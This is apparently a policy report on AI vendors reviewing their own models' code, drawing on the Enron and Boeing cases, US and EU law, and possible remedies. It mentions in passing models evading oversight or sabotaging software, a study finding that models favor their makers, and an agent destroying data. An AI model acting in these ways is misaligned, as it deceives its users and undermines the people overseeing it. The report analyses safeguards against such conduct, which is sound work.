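The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. Enron paid Andersen $27 million for the consulting and $25 million for the audit, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen could therefore lose more than the audit fee if it upset Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped design.

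Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems, to the public companies they audit. The act also requires the lead audit partner to rotate, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors.

The reform seems to have helped, but it left the client paying the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those it could not inspect. The evidence on rotating partners is more mixed. One study found more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change of partner, but new partners also know less about the client. The board's inspectors still complain that some auditors follow procedures without noticing larger problems.

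A similar rule for AI would stop a company that sells a coding agent from also selling the review of that agent's code. Enron is an imperfect comparison for customers, though, because its managers benefited from a lenient audit at investors' expense, whereas a business that pays for code review usually wants to find the bugs before its own software breaks. The comparison fits better when the vendor reviews its own product and other people bear much of the loss.

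AI auditors also lack the settled rules that accountants have, and a yearly audit would miss most of what happens in a project that releases new versions every few weeks. An auditor could more usefully examine how the vendor decides which changes need a human reviewer and then test a sample.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, because they know the aircraft and the agency would struggle to hire enough specialists to check everything itself. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

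By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

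The 96% figure may be less damning than it sounds, because a count of parts treats a seat bracket and a flight computer equally. The more serious failure was that the manufacturer had so much influence over checks on systems that could bring down the plane. Similarly, a vendor could reasonably let its model review most changes as long as someone outside the vendor reviews the dangerous ones.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. The FAA delegated authority that it could take back, but no public agency has to approve Claude Code or Bun before release. A model reviewing code has no salary to lose, so it would not face the pressure that Boeing's employees described, but the vendor can rewrite its instructions, which is easier than intimidating an engineer. Aviation-style certification would also be far too expensive for most software, since a typical bug injures nobody and the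 developer can fix it the same day.

### What American law requires

None of the laws discussed here seems to require a vendor to disclose that its own model wrote its code, or to have anyone else review that code. Some apply to this arrangement indirectly.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every three months. A developer that relies on Claude to write its security software would presumably have to consider whether Claude could sabotage that software.

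The state receives only the developer's summary, and neither California's law nor New York's provides a way to verify it independently. Both laws call for developers to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York requires large developers to register and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for reports, but its law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not.

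Illinois modeled its SB 315 on these two laws and added an independent audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules and assesses its internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

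| Safeguard | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | None for lead auditors; others disclose theirs | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | Independent of the result, and preferably not from the company | Independent of the result; the company may pay |
| Reliance on one client | Auditors avoid heavy dependence | No specific limit |
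| Consulting for the same client | Separate from auditing | No specific rule |
| Changing sides | Waiting period | No specific rule |
| Conflicts of interest | Public disclosure | Disclosure in the audit report |

The law gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking to protect its secrets. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

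The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most bad code. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if a model helps create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control. If Claude unintentionally misused a library and the resulting bug destroyed $2 billion worth of customers' data, the loss would be large enough, but the incident would probably not qualify.

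Two California laws from September 2026 regulate auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The other requires a public registry by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting the covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that they would add to a patchwork of standards. Virginia is studying a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These measures could reduce the shortage of auditors, but they don't require anyone to audit a vendor's code.

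### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to help show they comply. Kwon and Casper think the act probably covers most internal use of such models, though nobody has tested this reading. A company must provide detailed reports on a model's abilities and risks only when it puts the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process. A model like the pre-release Claude that rewrote Bun could therefore do important work before regulators see a detailed report.

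The code's Commitment 8 comes closest to separation of duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for one team to do everything. But the responsibilities concern large-scale "systemic" risks rather than ordinary bugs, and a company can assign them to its own employees. The code also calls for outside evaluations, at least if the company can find qualified evaluators.

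The Cyber Resilience Act covers more ordinary software. It requires manufacturers to design digital products securely, take care when using third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. Claude Code would probably count as a digital product because customers install it on their own machines. The act applies whether a person or a model wrote the code. However, manufacturers may assess their own compliance for most products, and only some of the more sensitive categories need an outside assessor.

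The EU's new product liability rules apply to products marketed from December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that its engineers acted reasonably when they trusted the model. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it still controls the software.

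The directive covers only some kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand must compensate people for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers damage to private property and data, but not to data used for business. If a bug in Bun corrupted an online shop's orders, the shop would have to rely on its contract or other law.

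Liability may also fall on the vendor's customer. Januschewsky builds software with Claude Code and was about to test an app with outside users. If a finished app built this way injured someone, the victim would most naturally sue the company selling the app, even if Claude had written the faulty code.

The directive's provision on evidence may be the most useful one for this conflict. A court can order a company to disclose relevant material, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A victim might therefore obtain the session transcripts and review records that vendors normally keep private. But each country has to write the directive into its own law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

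A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI in cases where the victim must prove fault. The European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member's argument for them: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

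| Law | Most relevant duty | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks from internal use | The developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | The developer | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An auditor the developer hires | 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for systemic risks | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | 2025 |
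| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products securely and fix vulnerabilities | Usually the manufacturer | Incident reporting from September 2026; most duties from December 2027 |
| EU product liability rules | Compensate people for certain harms | A court, after the harm | December 2026 |

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies would address different parts of the conflict.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
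|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of critical parts | The vendor's control over the most dangerous decisions | Bugs in code the reviewers did not read | Expert time and delay |
| A second company's model | Some errors that the first model cannot see | The vendor's power to ignore the findings | Fees and false alarms |
| Published review records | Outsiders' ignorance of who checked what | Careless reviews that look normal on paper | Some help to attackers |
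| Independent incident investigation | The vendor's control over the explanation | The harm that has already happened | Permanent staff and access to logs |

Outside review is affordable only if the vendor can identify the critical parts. If an expert reads 150 lines an hour and charges $300 an hour (both figures are invented), reading the roughly 27,000 lines of unsafe code that Bun had in July would take 180 hours and cost $54,000. Reading all 780,000 lines would take 5,200 hours and cost about $1.6 million, more than nine times the list price of the tokens for the rewrite. The $54,000 estimate is probably too low, because the expert would also need to read some of the surrounding code, but it's still a reasonable expense for software that thousands of programs depend on. Somebody other than the vendor should help choose the parts, since the vendor may not know where its model's worst mistakes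 are.

A second company's model could review every change for much less. Anthropic charges roughly $20 for a review, and at that price 1,000 changes would cost $20,000. The difficulty may be getting permission, since Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, restrict the use of their services to build competitors. Brookings reports that Anthropic blocked xAI in January 2026 after xAI used Claude through the coding tool Cursor. The vendors could solve this with a narrow exception for safety and security reviews.

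A vendor may have more reason to get a rival's model to check its incident reports than its pull requests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models play down controversies involving their makers, in ways that show up only in statistical tests over many answers. Claude models often favored Anthropic, though they sometimes disclosed the conflict. Experiments on code have found little loyalty of this kind.

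Published review records cost the least because the vendor's systems already store most of the information. They would show which model wrote each change, who read it and what the reviewer objected to. Experiments on disclosure suggest that publishing these records will not make ordinary users much better at judging risk, but auditors, insurers and courts could use them. Attackers could also use them to find code that nobody had read. A vendor could delay publishing the most sensitive entries until an outsider had reviewed the code, which would also give it a reason to arrange the review promptly.

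Independent investigation would help most in disputes like the one over Kiro, where one company holds all the evidence. Transport accident investigation is a better model for this than financial auditing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but does not certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend. Raji and colleagues note that it has already analyzed crashes of self-driving cars. A similar body for software could not investigate every bug, but it might take cases in which an agent destroyed important data, caused a long outage or affected many customers. It would need the power to demand transcripts before the vendor deleted them. It could also compare failures at different vendors, which no single customer or vendor can do.
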